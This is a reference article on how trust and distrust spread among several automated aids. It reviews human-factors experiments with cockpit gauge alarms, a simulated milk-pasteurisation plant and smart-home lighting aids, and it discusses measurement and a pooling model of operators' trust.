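# System-wide trust: how trust and distrust spread across multiple automated aids

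## What does it mean for trust to spread between automated aids?

System-wide trust occurs when a person who uses several automated aids trusts them as one unit, so that the record of one aid affects trust in the others. Automated aids are devices or programs that detect, diagnose, recommend or act for a person. Examples include cockpit alarms, pump controllers and voice assistants that set the lights. In the opposite pattern, component-specific trust, the person trusts each aid according to its own record. Which pattern people follow is a question in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It arises wherever one person supervises several aids at once, as a driver does in a car with collision warnings, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

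Suppose an operator steers a drone on a screen while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge has its own aid, which signals when a reading leaves the safe range. Both aids are always right for the first hour, but then the left-hand aid starts to make mistakes. Some are false alarms, where it reports a problem that does not exist, and others are misses, where it fails to report a problem that does. Its reliability, the percentage of the time it is right, drops to 70%. The right-hand aid shares no parts with it and still makes no mistakes. An operator with component-specific trust would grow wary of the left-hand aid but still act at once on the right-hand one, while an operator with system-wide trust would start double-checking both.

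Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, put 36 people in roughly this position and concluded that they formed "one overall perceived reliability value" for the whole system. Later experiments with four and eight gauges pointed the same way, according to the summary by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

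### Trust in a part and trust in the whole

Most of this literature follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter to the definition because an operator who could read every gauge perfectly and instantly would not need to trust any aid.

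Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits what a machine can do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, which leads people to depend on a machine when they should not. Trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads them to neglect a machine that would help. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good machines from bad. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Functional specificity, the property that bears most directly on groups of aids, is the degree to which a person's trust follows the capability of each function or mode rather than that of the entire system.

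A person's trust can be well calibrated to a system as a whole but badly calibrated to every part of it. Suppose the drone operator trusts both aids as if each were right 85% of the time, when one is right 100% of the time and the other 70%. The operator's trust matches the pair's average accuracy, but it is 15 points too low for the good aid and 15 points too high for the faulty one. Researchers who used a questionnaire only about "the automation" would miss both errors.

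Lee and See read the process-control experiments available to them as evidence that trust can attach to particular controllers, so low specificity may not be the norm. They add that how specific trust is depends on the information operators see and on their goals. They also describe ways of forming trust that would make it more likely to spread. People sometimes reason about an agent's record case by case, but they also judge the agent by the category it seems to belong to and react emotionally when it breaks their expectations. An operator who thinks of both devices as "the gauge alarms" puts them in one category, even though each has its own record.

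Sometimes trust or distrust should spread between aids. If two aids draw on the same sensor or run the same software, the failure of one is evidence about the other, and a careful operator should lower trust in both. The case for component-specific trust depends on the aids being independent. Sometimes an operator should also stop using reliable aids for practical reasons. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while all of its subsystems work. In such a plant, the failure of one subsystem is reason enough to stop using the rest, even if their mechanisms are independent.

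### Contagion in two directions, and contrast

Trust contagion occurs when a change of trust in one aid moves trust in another in the same direction. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* also uses the word *contagion* for the effect of one aid's errors on neighbouring aids. Trust contagion can do harm in two ways. In pull-down, a faulty aid lowers trust in a reliable one, and the operator wastes time checking alarms that are always right. In pull-up, good aids raise trust in an unreliable one, and the operator acts on alarms that are often wrong or is reassured by the aid's silence when it may have missed a problem.

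Pull-down is easier to observe than pull-up. The experimenter lets one aid fail and watches whether trust in the others drops. Pull-up can occur even while trust is falling. When the left-hand aid begins to err, the operator's trust in it goes down, and the only sign of pull-up is that it does not go down far enough. To detect this, an experimenter needs a comparison, such as a second group of people who use an equally faulty aid alone or among other faulty ones. Lee and See also report that trust has inertia and declines over a period after a fault, so a rating taken soon after the first errors may be higher than the aid's new reliability warrants only because the operator's trust has not finished adjusting.

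Trust can also move the opposite way. In a contrast effect, people trust a reliable aid more because another one fails. Lopez and colleagues found an apparent case in a simulated smart home, where 82 students could have automated aids set the lights in four rooms. All the aids worked perfectly at first, and then the living-room aid fell to 60% reliability. Among students who heard the same voice for every room, average trust in that aid dropped from 47 to 21 on a 100-point scale, while trust in the faultless bedroom aid rose from 45 to 68. The researchers classed this as system-wide trust because one aid's failure coincided with changes in trust for all of them, though the direction is the reverse of pull-down. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the initial ratings under 50 were far too low for aids that had made no errors, and the later rise may have been a late correction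 unrelated to the living room.

Most of the human-factors experiments study distrust spreading from failure, but general-purpose AI systems raise a worry about trust spreading from success. The same person may use one of these systems, such as a chatbot, for many kinds of task. If it does well at writing code, which the user can test by running it, the user may also trust its advice on medicine or strategy, which they cannot soon test.

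### What averaging would do

A small formula makes the patterns easier to compare. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any experiment:

trust in aid *i* = (1 − *w*) × its own reliability + *w* × the group's average reliability

Here *w* is the pooling weight, which runs from 0 to 1. At *w* = 0, trust is component-specific and, under this formula, perfectly calibrated. At *w* = 1, every aid receives the same trust, the single overall value that Keller and Rice described. In between, people distinguish between the aids, but their view of the group affects how much they trust each one.

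When *w* is 0.5, trust in each aid is halfway between its own reliability and the average reliability of all the aids. The two gauges are right 100% and 70% of the time, so the average is 85%, and trust is 92.5 in the good gauge and 77.5 in the faulty one. Pull-down lowers trust in the good gauge by 7.5 points, and pull-up raises trust in the faulty one by the same amount. With eight aids, seven always right and one right 70% of the time, the average is 96.25%. Trust is then about 98.1 in each good aid and about 83.1 in the faulty one.

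| Number of aids, one of them at 70% and the rest at 100% | Group average | Trust in each good aid | Trust in the faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 96.25 | 81.25 |
| 8 | 96.25 | 98.1 | 83.1 |

Averaging therefore lowers trust in good aids and raises it in bad ones. If *n* is the number of aids and *d* is the gap in reliability between the good aids and the faulty one, trust in each good aid falls by *w* × *d* ÷ *n*, and trust in the faulty aid rises by *w* × *d* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. As more good aids join the group, the fall approaches zero and the rise approaches *w* × *d*, here 15 points, so the greater danger in a large group of mostly good aids is overtrust in the faulty one.

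In every row of the table, the gap in trust between good and faulty aids is 15 points, half of the true gap of 30. An experiment could find the same shrunken gap without any spread of trust if operators have poor resolution, meaning that they judge each aid separately but rate them all within a narrow band. A single measurement cannot distinguish the two cases. Experiments can distinguish them by testing whether trust in the good aid changes when its neighbour starts to fail, or is lower than in a control group whose aids all work.

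Researchers also differ in how much pooling they require before they call trust system-wide. Lopez and colleagues count any contamination between components, which means any *w* above 0 in the formula. Rice and colleagues first describe an operator who ignores the reliability of the individual aid and judges the system as a whole, which is *w* = 1. They then restate this as one unreliable aid lowering trust in the others, which needs only a small *w*. Two papers can therefore both report system-wide trust when the effects they found differ greatly in size.

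The formula counts every aid equally, but Lee and See report that the worst behaviour of an automated system tends to govern trust in it. If the faulty aid counts double in the average of two, then at the same *w*, trust in the good aid falls to 90 and trust in the faulty one to 75, so pull-down is stronger and pull-up is weaker. If failures do weigh more heavily than successes, evidence of strong pull-down is not grounds for predicting equally strong pull-up. The formula also cannot produce contrast, since no *w* between 0 and 1 makes trust in one aid rise when another gets worse.

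### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods for measuring it and groups them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Studies of multiple aids have mainly used self-reports and behaviour.

Self-reports are usually ratings. Rice and colleagues asked people to rate each device from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust), and Lopez and colleagues used a sliding scale from 0 to 100 for each room. Ratings can reveal contagion only if people rate each aid separately.

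The simplest behavioural measure of trust is the agreement rate, the share of occasions on which a person's decision matches the aid's. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used it in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with four gauges whose aids were 70% or 100% reliable. Experimenters also time responses and record how often people check the raw information before they act. These measures can reveal a lack of trust that the agreement rate misses, as when an operator agrees with every alarm from a perfect aid but only after checking the gauge each time.

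People's behaviour towards an alarm can be divided into compliance, which is acting as directed when the alarm signals a problem, and reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. False alarms give people reason to stop complying, and misses give them reason to stop relying. Two aids that are both 70% reliable can therefore require opposite precautions if one gives false alarms and the other misses problems.

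People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour, and Lee and See explain why this is to be expected. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Someone who trusts an aid may lack the time to switch it on, or may feel confident enough to do the job by hand. An overloaded operator may use an aid without much trust in it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that people can make the same decision to depend on an aid whether or not they think it trustworthy, so behaviour alone cannot show whether they trust it. In the smart-home experiment, the students' trust ratings depended on whether the rooms shared one voice or had four, but the number of voices made no reliable difference to how often they used the aids.

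A US Army study shows how wide the gap can be. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each on a flight-like simulator. Each trial combined four tasks: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available for all four, and aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt to do so. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the first trial and a 12-item trust checklist after each one.

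General readiness to trust predicted the checklist scores. Neither measure predicted how long the aviators left the automation running, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. The task mattered far more. They switched on automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for systems monitoring. They accepted prompts more often when they reported a higher mental workload. Their use of automation did not differ between 70% and 90% reliability, and Ranes and colleagues suggest this may be because both levels seemed good enough.

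Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the two generally correlate positively, though the strength of the relationship varies widely. The Army design would also weaken any measured link, because the checklist came once per trial and covered the automation for all four tasks, while the aviators chose task by task whether to use it. An aviator who trusted the tracking automation but doubted the communications automation had to express both attitudes in one set of answers. The study also could not have detected pull-down or pull-up, because reliability changed between trials but not between the four aids within a trial. Detecting either effect requires a design in which one aid fails while the others keep working.

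## Did process-plant operators judge each machine separately?

In the 1990s, researchers studying process control, the running of continuous industrial processes, tested whether distrust spreads between machines in a simulated milk plant. They found that distrust could spread from one function of a machine to another, but operators did not extend it to independent machines.

### How the simulated plant works

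The plant pasteurises milk by heating it enough to make it safe without burning it. Muir and Moray (1996) used it for two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee (2020), who is not the Lee of Lee and See, later rebuilt it and described how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk enters a main vat, and a pump moves it from there to a heater. A three-way valve then directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again.

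The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. In Jieun Lee's version, the plant shuts down if the vat runs empty. The operator sets the flow and temperature of the heater's steam by hand. The pump can run in manual mode, where the operator types in a target flow, or in automatic mode, where a controller matches the pump's flow to the rate at which milk enters the plant. The time operators spend in automatic mode is a behavioural measure that researchers can compare with the trust ratings.

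These machines affect one another. If the pump runs too fast, the milk spends less time in the heater and may come out too cold, so a pump fault can look like a heating fault. An operator has to work out which machine is faulty before they can distrust only that one.

The experimenters introduced faults by changing what the pump did, what its display showed, or both. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% more, or a flow that varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high, or a figure with random error. Combining the three kinds of pump with the three kinds of display gave nine plants, one of them without faults.

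### Distrust within one machine and between machines

Muir and Moray recruited graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics for their first experiment and engineering graduate students for their second. According to Jieun Lee, they trained each person for at least seven sessions and until the person successfully pasteurised an average of 80% of the milk leaving the main vat. The faults were constant and variable errors of control and display, which the replication later copied.

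Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of that component, an effect this reference calls pull-down. They found no pull-down between that component and an independent component of the same plant, or other systems.

The two functions were probably the pump's control of the flow and its display of the flow. Jieun Lee's questionnaire, adapted from Muir and Moray's, covers how far operators trust the pump to respond accurately, how far they trust its display, and how far they trust the pump overall. The independent component was probably the three-way valve, for which Muir and Moray found no significant effect.

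Distrust can reasonably spread from one function of a machine to another when an operator is unsure which is faulty. Suppose an operator asks for 50 litres a second and the display shows 55. The pump may be running 10% too fast or the display may be reading 10% too high, and the operator cannot tell which from the number alone. Muir and Moray reported that their operators could notice both kinds of error, which weakens this explanation for the spread of distrust but does not rule it out. In Jieun Lee's replication, nine of the 12 operators noticed that something was wrong but could not say how control errors differed from display errors.

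The finding about other systems may also be explained by the instructions operators received. Jieun Lee, who followed the original procedure, told participants that equipment problems might make the settings differ from one plant to the next. If Muir and Moray gave the same warning, their operators had been told in advance that a fault in one plant didn't indicate a fault in another.

Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's performance. A fault may not affect performance because the operator can often work around it. If a pump always runs 10% fast, the operator can set a lower rate and lose no milk. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error did, perhaps because operators could learn to correct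 for the constant one.

Distrust may have stayed with the faulty machine partly because operators paid attention to competence. Output depends on the whole plant, so if operators had judged every machine by the amount of good milk, a bad pump would have lowered their trust in the valve as well. Watching how each machine behaves gives operators separate evidence about each one.

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

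### When one of three subsystems fails

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment gave operators more machines to choose between. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each participant ran a pasteuriser with two pumps and one heater, and could set each to manual or automatic control. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. After every trial, participants rated their trust on a 10-point scale. The ratings rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

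According to Lee and See, the fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar but functionally independent controllers. They also describe ratings of trust in the whole pasteurisation system from this experiment. Those ratings cannot show whether distrust spread from one controller to another, so the finding must rest on other measures.

Lee and Moray (1994) found clearer evidence that operators judged each machine separately. They used a multitrait-multimethod analysis, which tests whether different measures of the same attitude agree better than measures of different attitudes. Trust was specific to each automatic controller and independent of self-confidence, the operators' belief in their own ability to do the job by hand. The second result matters because an operator might switch a faultless heater to manual control out of self-confidence alone, and an experimenter could mistake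 the switch for pull-down.

Lee and Moray also modelled how trust changes from trial to trial. As Yang and colleagues summarise the 1992 model, it has this form:

trust on this trial = a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a pump fault occurred

A single fault lowers trust most right away, and the effect then fades exponentially because past trust carries over. Suppose 80% of the effect carries over from each trial to the next. A fault that lowers trust by 3 points then leaves a loss of 2.4 points one trial later and about 1 point after five trials. If distrust that had spread to a second machine faded in the same way, a questionnaire at the end of the experiment could miss it, and ratings after every trial would be more likely to detect it.

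The output term also suggests how distrust might spread between machines in a plant. A failing pump can reduce the amount of good milk, and the poor output may lower trust in machines that are working properly. Muir and Moray found that trust fell even when performance did not suffer, which suggests that operators based their trust on more than output.

Operators who stop trusting a machine may also struggle to trust it again. Lee and See suggest that trust did not fully recover after the fault partly because people cannot watch an automatic pump controller at work while they run the pump by hand. Pull-down would make this problem worse, because if operators also switched off the automation on a good machine, they would stop seeing the successes that could correct their mistake.

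*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) used a similar plant to compare trust in automation with trust in a human partner. Participants could hand the pump over to an automatic controller in one condition, and in another to what they believed was a second operator but was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the partner's performance declined, and it was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants thought the partner was a machine. This shows that people's beliefs about what is running a machine can change how they act on their trust, even when the controller is the same. Because participants could delegate only the pump, the results do not show whether distrust spreads between machines.

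### What the replications tested

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study, a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues, and records it as failed. The failure concerned how trust develops, not whether distrust spreads between machines.

Muir expected trust in machines to grow as trust between people was thought to grow, based first on predictability, then dependability and finally faith. In the questionnaire, predictability is how far the operator can predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, dependability is how far the operator can count on the pump to do its job, and faith is how far the operator expects it to cope with other situations in future. Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and later predictability.

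Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students, who completed an average of 9.7 training sessions before starting on the nine plants. Three failed to maintain the volume in the main vat and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine students. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each of the three answers accounted for, where 1 is all of it.

| When the operators answered | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
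|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After the last run in the faultless plant | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust every time. This may be partly because of the wording, since asking whether people can count on a pump is close to asking whether they trust it. Answers about predictability and dependability also overlapped so much at two of the four points that it was hard to separate their effects.

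*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments with the reprogrammed plant. The second used engineering students to match the original participants more closely. In both experiments, dependability best predicted trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. These results agree with Jieun Lee's conclusion that trust did not begin with faith.

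Neither replication overturns the original finding about independent machines or adds support for it. Jieun Lee asked only about trust in the pump, because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect on trust in the valve. Without ratings for the valve, the study could not test for spread between components. Long and colleagues present their results as a test of the order in which trust develops, and their abstract reports no comparison between components.

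Jieun Lee's operators rated the pump's control and display separately on 100-point scales, so the data can be checked for spread between the two. In the faultless plant, average trust was 84 for the control and 82 for the display. When only the display was erratic, the averages were 76 for the control and 78 for the display. Trust in the control was lower even though the pump delivered exactly what the operator requested, which is the direction Muir and Moray's finding would predict. When only the control was erratic, however, the averages were 86 and 82, so neither fell. None of the effects on these separate ratings was statistically significant, so the pattern may be chance.

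Operators in the replication also kept the pump in automatic mode for much longer, about 64% of the time compared with about 12% in Muir and Moray's study. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation by 2018, or that the operators found manual control hard and lacked confidence in their own ability. Controlling the pump manually more often may have given the original operators a better feel for how it responded, and so made it easier to tell its faults from those of other machines.

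### Few people, long practice and different machines

These experiments used small samples. Jieun Lee describes the 12 students in the replication as an enlarged number, which implies that Muir and Moray had fewer. A small study can miss a modest effect even if it detects a large one. In the replication, an erratic display lowered average overall trust in the pump from 83 to 75, but with nine people that difference was only just statistically significant.

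Under the illustrative formula from the first section, if one of three machines becomes 30 points less reliable than the others, trust in each good machine falls by 10 points when operators pool completely (a pooling weight of 1) and by 5 points when the weight is 0.5. With nine operators whose ratings varied as much as those in the replication, a 10-point fall would probably be statistically significant and a 5-point fall would not. The process-control findings are therefore better evidence against complete pooling than against moderate pull-down. They provide little evidence about pull-up, which needs a different comparison.

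The participants had more practice than laboratory volunteers usually get. Lee and Moray's participants completed 60 trials over three days. Muir and Moray's had at least seven training sessions before the main experiment, and in Jieun Lee's version each person then completed 36 runs of 80 steps. This much practice gives people time to learn what each machine normally does, which may be one reason the results differed from those of later experiments with cockpit gauges, described in the next section, where distrust did spread.

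The machines also did visibly different jobs. A pump moves milk, a heater changes its temperature and a valve directs its flow, so an operator can look for each one's errors in a different place. Gauge aids all do the same job, which makes them easier to treat as a single group. But Lee and Moray's plant had two pumps, and Lee and See describe the controllers that operators still trusted after the fault as similar to the one that failed. Differences between the machines can therefore explain only part of the result.

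## Does one faulty cockpit aid lower trust in reliable ones?

In simulated flight tasks, unlike in the milk plant, a faulty aid lowered people's trust in the reliable aids beside it. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments by Stephen Rice and his colleagues, whose participants monitored two, four or eight gauges, each with its own aid. All three experiments found this pull-down in trust, but it is less clear whether participants went further and applied a single level of trust to the whole system.

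### Two gauges and a tracking task

Keller and Rice had 36 participants simulate flying a drone by tracking a moving target on a screen while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants could agree with an aid or ignore it.

Keller and Rice presented this experiment at a conference in 2009. Their journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), appears to cover the same work, though later papers date it to 2010. Rice and colleagues later wrote that the reliability levels in the article were 100%, 85% and 75%, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable ones.

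If participants had one perfect aid and one that was 75% reliable, and pooled the two aids' records completely, they would treat each aid as right 87.5% of the time. Keller and Rice concluded that their data fitted complete pooling.

The tracking task may have made pooling more likely. People following a moving target have little time to work out which aid made an error, and even less to keep a separate record for each. Using one rule for both gauges, such as looking at the gauge after every alarm, takes less effort. Rice and colleagues also point out that the sample was small and came from one university, and that the faulty aid made up half of the system because there were only two gauges.

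### Four gauges and no second task

Rice and Geels (2010) addressed some of these problems in an experiment with four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with a faulty aid. They dropped the tracking task, and the faulty aid missed problems instead of giving false alarms. They also varied how much information and feedback participants received. Participants' trust still followed a system-wide pattern, so a faulty aid can lower trust in reliable ones even when there is no second task and fewer than half the aids are faulty.

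The four-gauge study that Geels and colleagues reported in 2011 is so similar that it may be the same experiment. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their agreement rates still pointed to what the researchers called a "largely" system-wide strategy.

If participants doubted the perfect aids only because they did not know which ones were perfect, information and feedback should have removed most of the doubt, but much of the pooling remained. Participants may not have believed what the experimenters told them, or they may have found it easier to use one rule for all four gauges even when they knew which aids were perfect.

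Agreement rates also help measure how many errors misplaced trust causes. When an aid is always right, every disagreement with it is an error, so an operator who agrees with it 92% of the time makes the wrong decision 8% of the time. Overtrust in a faulty aid also causes errors. If an aid is right 70% of the time and the operator agrees with it 90% of the time, at least 20% of the operator's decisions must be wrong.

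Agreement rates are harder to interpret as a measure of pooling, because they can differ between aids that an operator treats the same way. Suppose an operator accepts each aid's advice half of the time and reads the gauge correctly the other half. This operator agrees with a perfect aid every time but with a 70% reliable aid only 85% of the time, because reading the gauge exposes the aid's errors. Comparing the operators with a control group whose aids all work avoids this problem.

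### Eight gauges, with false alarms or misses

The experiment with eight gauges made that comparison possible. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice presented it in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published what seems to be the full version, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). The aid on the first gauge was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven aids were always right. According to Rice and colleagues, in one condition the first aid was also always right, and a larger sample than before allowed a more accurate estimate of the effect's size.

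Both kinds of error made participants comply less with the seven perfect aids' alarms and rely less on their silence, and false alarms had the larger effect on both.

The stronger effect of false alarms on both behaviours is unexpected given Meyer's (2001) distinction between compliance and reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) expect a single aid's false alarms to reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect) and its misses to reduce reliance.

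Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who did a tracking task while an alert warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. The on-off version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. It was right 75% of the time in both. When it gave more false alarms, pilots complied with it less but did better at the tracking task.

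Designers often prefer false alarms to misses because they assume that a missed danger does more harm. When real problems are rare, this choice can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a problem exists on one occasion in 100, and an aid detects every problem but also sounds on 5% of the safe occasions. It will give about five false alarms for every true one. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of alerts may be false.

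In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms from one aid did more than misses both to slow people's responses to the other aids' alarms and to make people check the other gauges while their aids were silent. If distrust had spread as Meyer's distinction suggests, false alarms would mainly have slowed responses, and misses would mainly have increased checking.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had already found a similar pattern with a single aid, where false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) summarises the experiment, but uses "compliance" and "reliance" the other way round from this report. People may therefore respond to other aids near a faulty one much as they respond to the faulty aid itself.

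### Are false alarms worse, or only easier to notice?

False alarms may spread more distrust than misses because operators are more likely to notice them. After a false alarm, the operator looks at the gauge and finds nothing wrong, but a miss goes unnoticed unless the operator reads the gauge or receives feedback. An aid that gives ten false alarms may therefore seem less reliable than one that misses ten problems.

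Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with a single type of aid by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones in a simulation with the help of a collision avoidance aid. The aid was either always right, 70% reliable and prone to false alarms, or 70% reliable and prone to misses (Yamani, 2025, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*).

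Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid produced false alarms or misses. In line with Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, participants complied less with an aid prone to false alarms and relied less on one prone to misses. Yamani also reports that trust grew during the experiment only among participants whose aid made no errors.

Jackson and colleagues did not test whether distrust spread from one aid to another, but their result may explain the earlier finding. If false alarms and misses reduce trust equally when they are equally noticeable, false alarms may have spread more distrust in the eight-gauge experiment because they were easier to notice. To test this, researchers would need to repeat that experiment with false alarms and misses that are equally noticeable.

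Yamani also reports a mediation analysis, which found that trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. A loss of reliance may therefore spread between gauges without any loss of trust. An operator who discovers a miss may start scanning the gauges and, if they are close together, may see the others while checking the faulty aid's gauge. The operator would then depend less on the silence of every aid while still believing that most of them are reliable.

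How people respond to errors also depends on what they lose by checking. Zuniga and colleagues asked 60 students to run a simulated mine. Students earned 3 units of mineral a second by keeping the mouse inside a moving box. They could also switch to another window to see whether a cart was full, with a tone to alert them. They gained 100 units for responding to a full cart and lost 50 for responding to one that was not ready.

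The four versions of the alert were equally good at distinguishing full carts from the rest, but some sounded more readily than others. The version that sounded least readily detected 67% of full carts and gave false alarms for 3% of the others, while the one that sounded most readily detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%. Students responded to about 97% of the tones on average, and this rate did not differ reliably between versions.

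Zuniga and colleagues suggest that students ignored the differences because they lost so little by responding to a false alarm. In the five seconds spent looking at a cart that was not ready, they would lose 15 units from the main task, compared with the 100 that a full cart would bring. When operators lose this little by checking, they can keep responding to an aid's alarms even if they know that some are false. If an alarm interrupts more important work, they have more reason to ignore it, and perhaps to ignore similar alarms from other aids.

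### Did participants hold one value for the whole system?

Complete pooling is a much stronger claim than pull-down. The table uses this reference's pooling formula to show how many percentage points of trust each perfect aid would lose in set-ups like the three experiments. The last column assumes complete pooling but gives the faulty aid as much weight as all the good ones combined.

| Gauges | Reliability of the one faulty aid | Loss with complete pooling | Loss with a pooling weight of 0.5 | Loss if the faulty aid counts as much as all the others |
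|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 7.5 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 8 | 70% | 3.75 | 1.9 | 15 |

With eight gauges and equal weights, even complete pooling would lower trust in each perfect aid by less than 4 points. The researchers still found that the faulty aid lowered trust in the perfect ones. Their larger sample may have allowed them to detect a small effect, or participants may have given the faulty aid more weight than its share of the system. The second explanation would fit Lee and See's evidence that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to govern trust in it.

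Adding reliable aids did not eliminate pull-down. Rice and colleagues conclude that operators grouped the aids regardless of how many there were. The pull-down may have become smaller, but comparing the three experiments cannot settle this, because the four-gauge experiment also differed from the two-gauge one in the type of error and the participants' workload. A clearer test would give different people two, four or eight gauges in otherwise identical conditions.

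Two findings fit partial pooling better than complete pooling. Geels and colleagues described the strategy in their experiment as "largely" system-wide, so participants may have distinguished somewhat between the aids. False alarms also caused more pull-down than misses, which is hard to explain if people track only the system's average reliability. Seven perfect aids and one 70% reliable aid have the same average whichever error the faulty aid makes. Complete pooling could still explain the difference if people form one value for the system from the errors they notice, and they notice more false alarms than misses. That value could then be well below the system's actual reliability.

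The small sample in the two-gauge experiment also makes complete pooling hard to establish. If the aids were 100% and 75% reliable and the pooling weight were 0.5, trust in them would still differ by 12.5 points, but 36 participants might be too few to detect that difference if individual responses vary widely. Finding no difference between two aids is therefore weaker evidence than finding that a perfect aid does worse beside a faulty one.

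Complete pooling would also strongly raise trust in the faulty aid (pull-up), since an operator with eight gauges would treat that aid as right about 96% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe report that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

The main findings from the gauge experiments show lower trust in perfect aids. They do not establish that perfect aids raised trust in the faulty one.

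### Was the distrust reasonable caution?

Participants could not know at first that some aids were perfect. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row, so ten correct signals are weak evidence that an aid never errs. The chance that such an aid makes no errors drops below 5% only after 29 signals.

Until an operator has enough experience with a particular aid, it can make sense to use the record of similar aids as evidence. Suppose the operator gives the group's average as much weight as ten observations of the aid itself. After ten observations, the pooling weight, which is the share given to the group average, is 0.5. After 90 observations, it is 0.1.

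If pull-down is caution of this kind, it should fade as people gain experience with each aid. That would fit the results from the well-practised milk-plant operators, but caution alone does not easily explain why participants in the four-gauge experiment kept pooling after they received information and feedback. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring trust repeatedly over a much longer period. If pull-down persisted after hundreds of correct signals, it would be hard to defend as a reasonable inference.

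The error rates also limit how far the results apply to real cockpits. Yamani describes the roughly 30% error rate in his group's earlier experiments as unrealistically high, and the four-gauge and eight-gauge experiments used the same rate for their faulty aids. With rarer errors, operators would have less reason to distrust the system, but each error might surprise them more, so pull-down could be weaker or stronger.

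The evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests, because several conference papers and journal articles appear to describe only three experiments, and Rice was an author of all of them. A newer study from a different group, Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, tested people who managed an automated collision avoidance aid while monitoring two drones as they flew to their goals.

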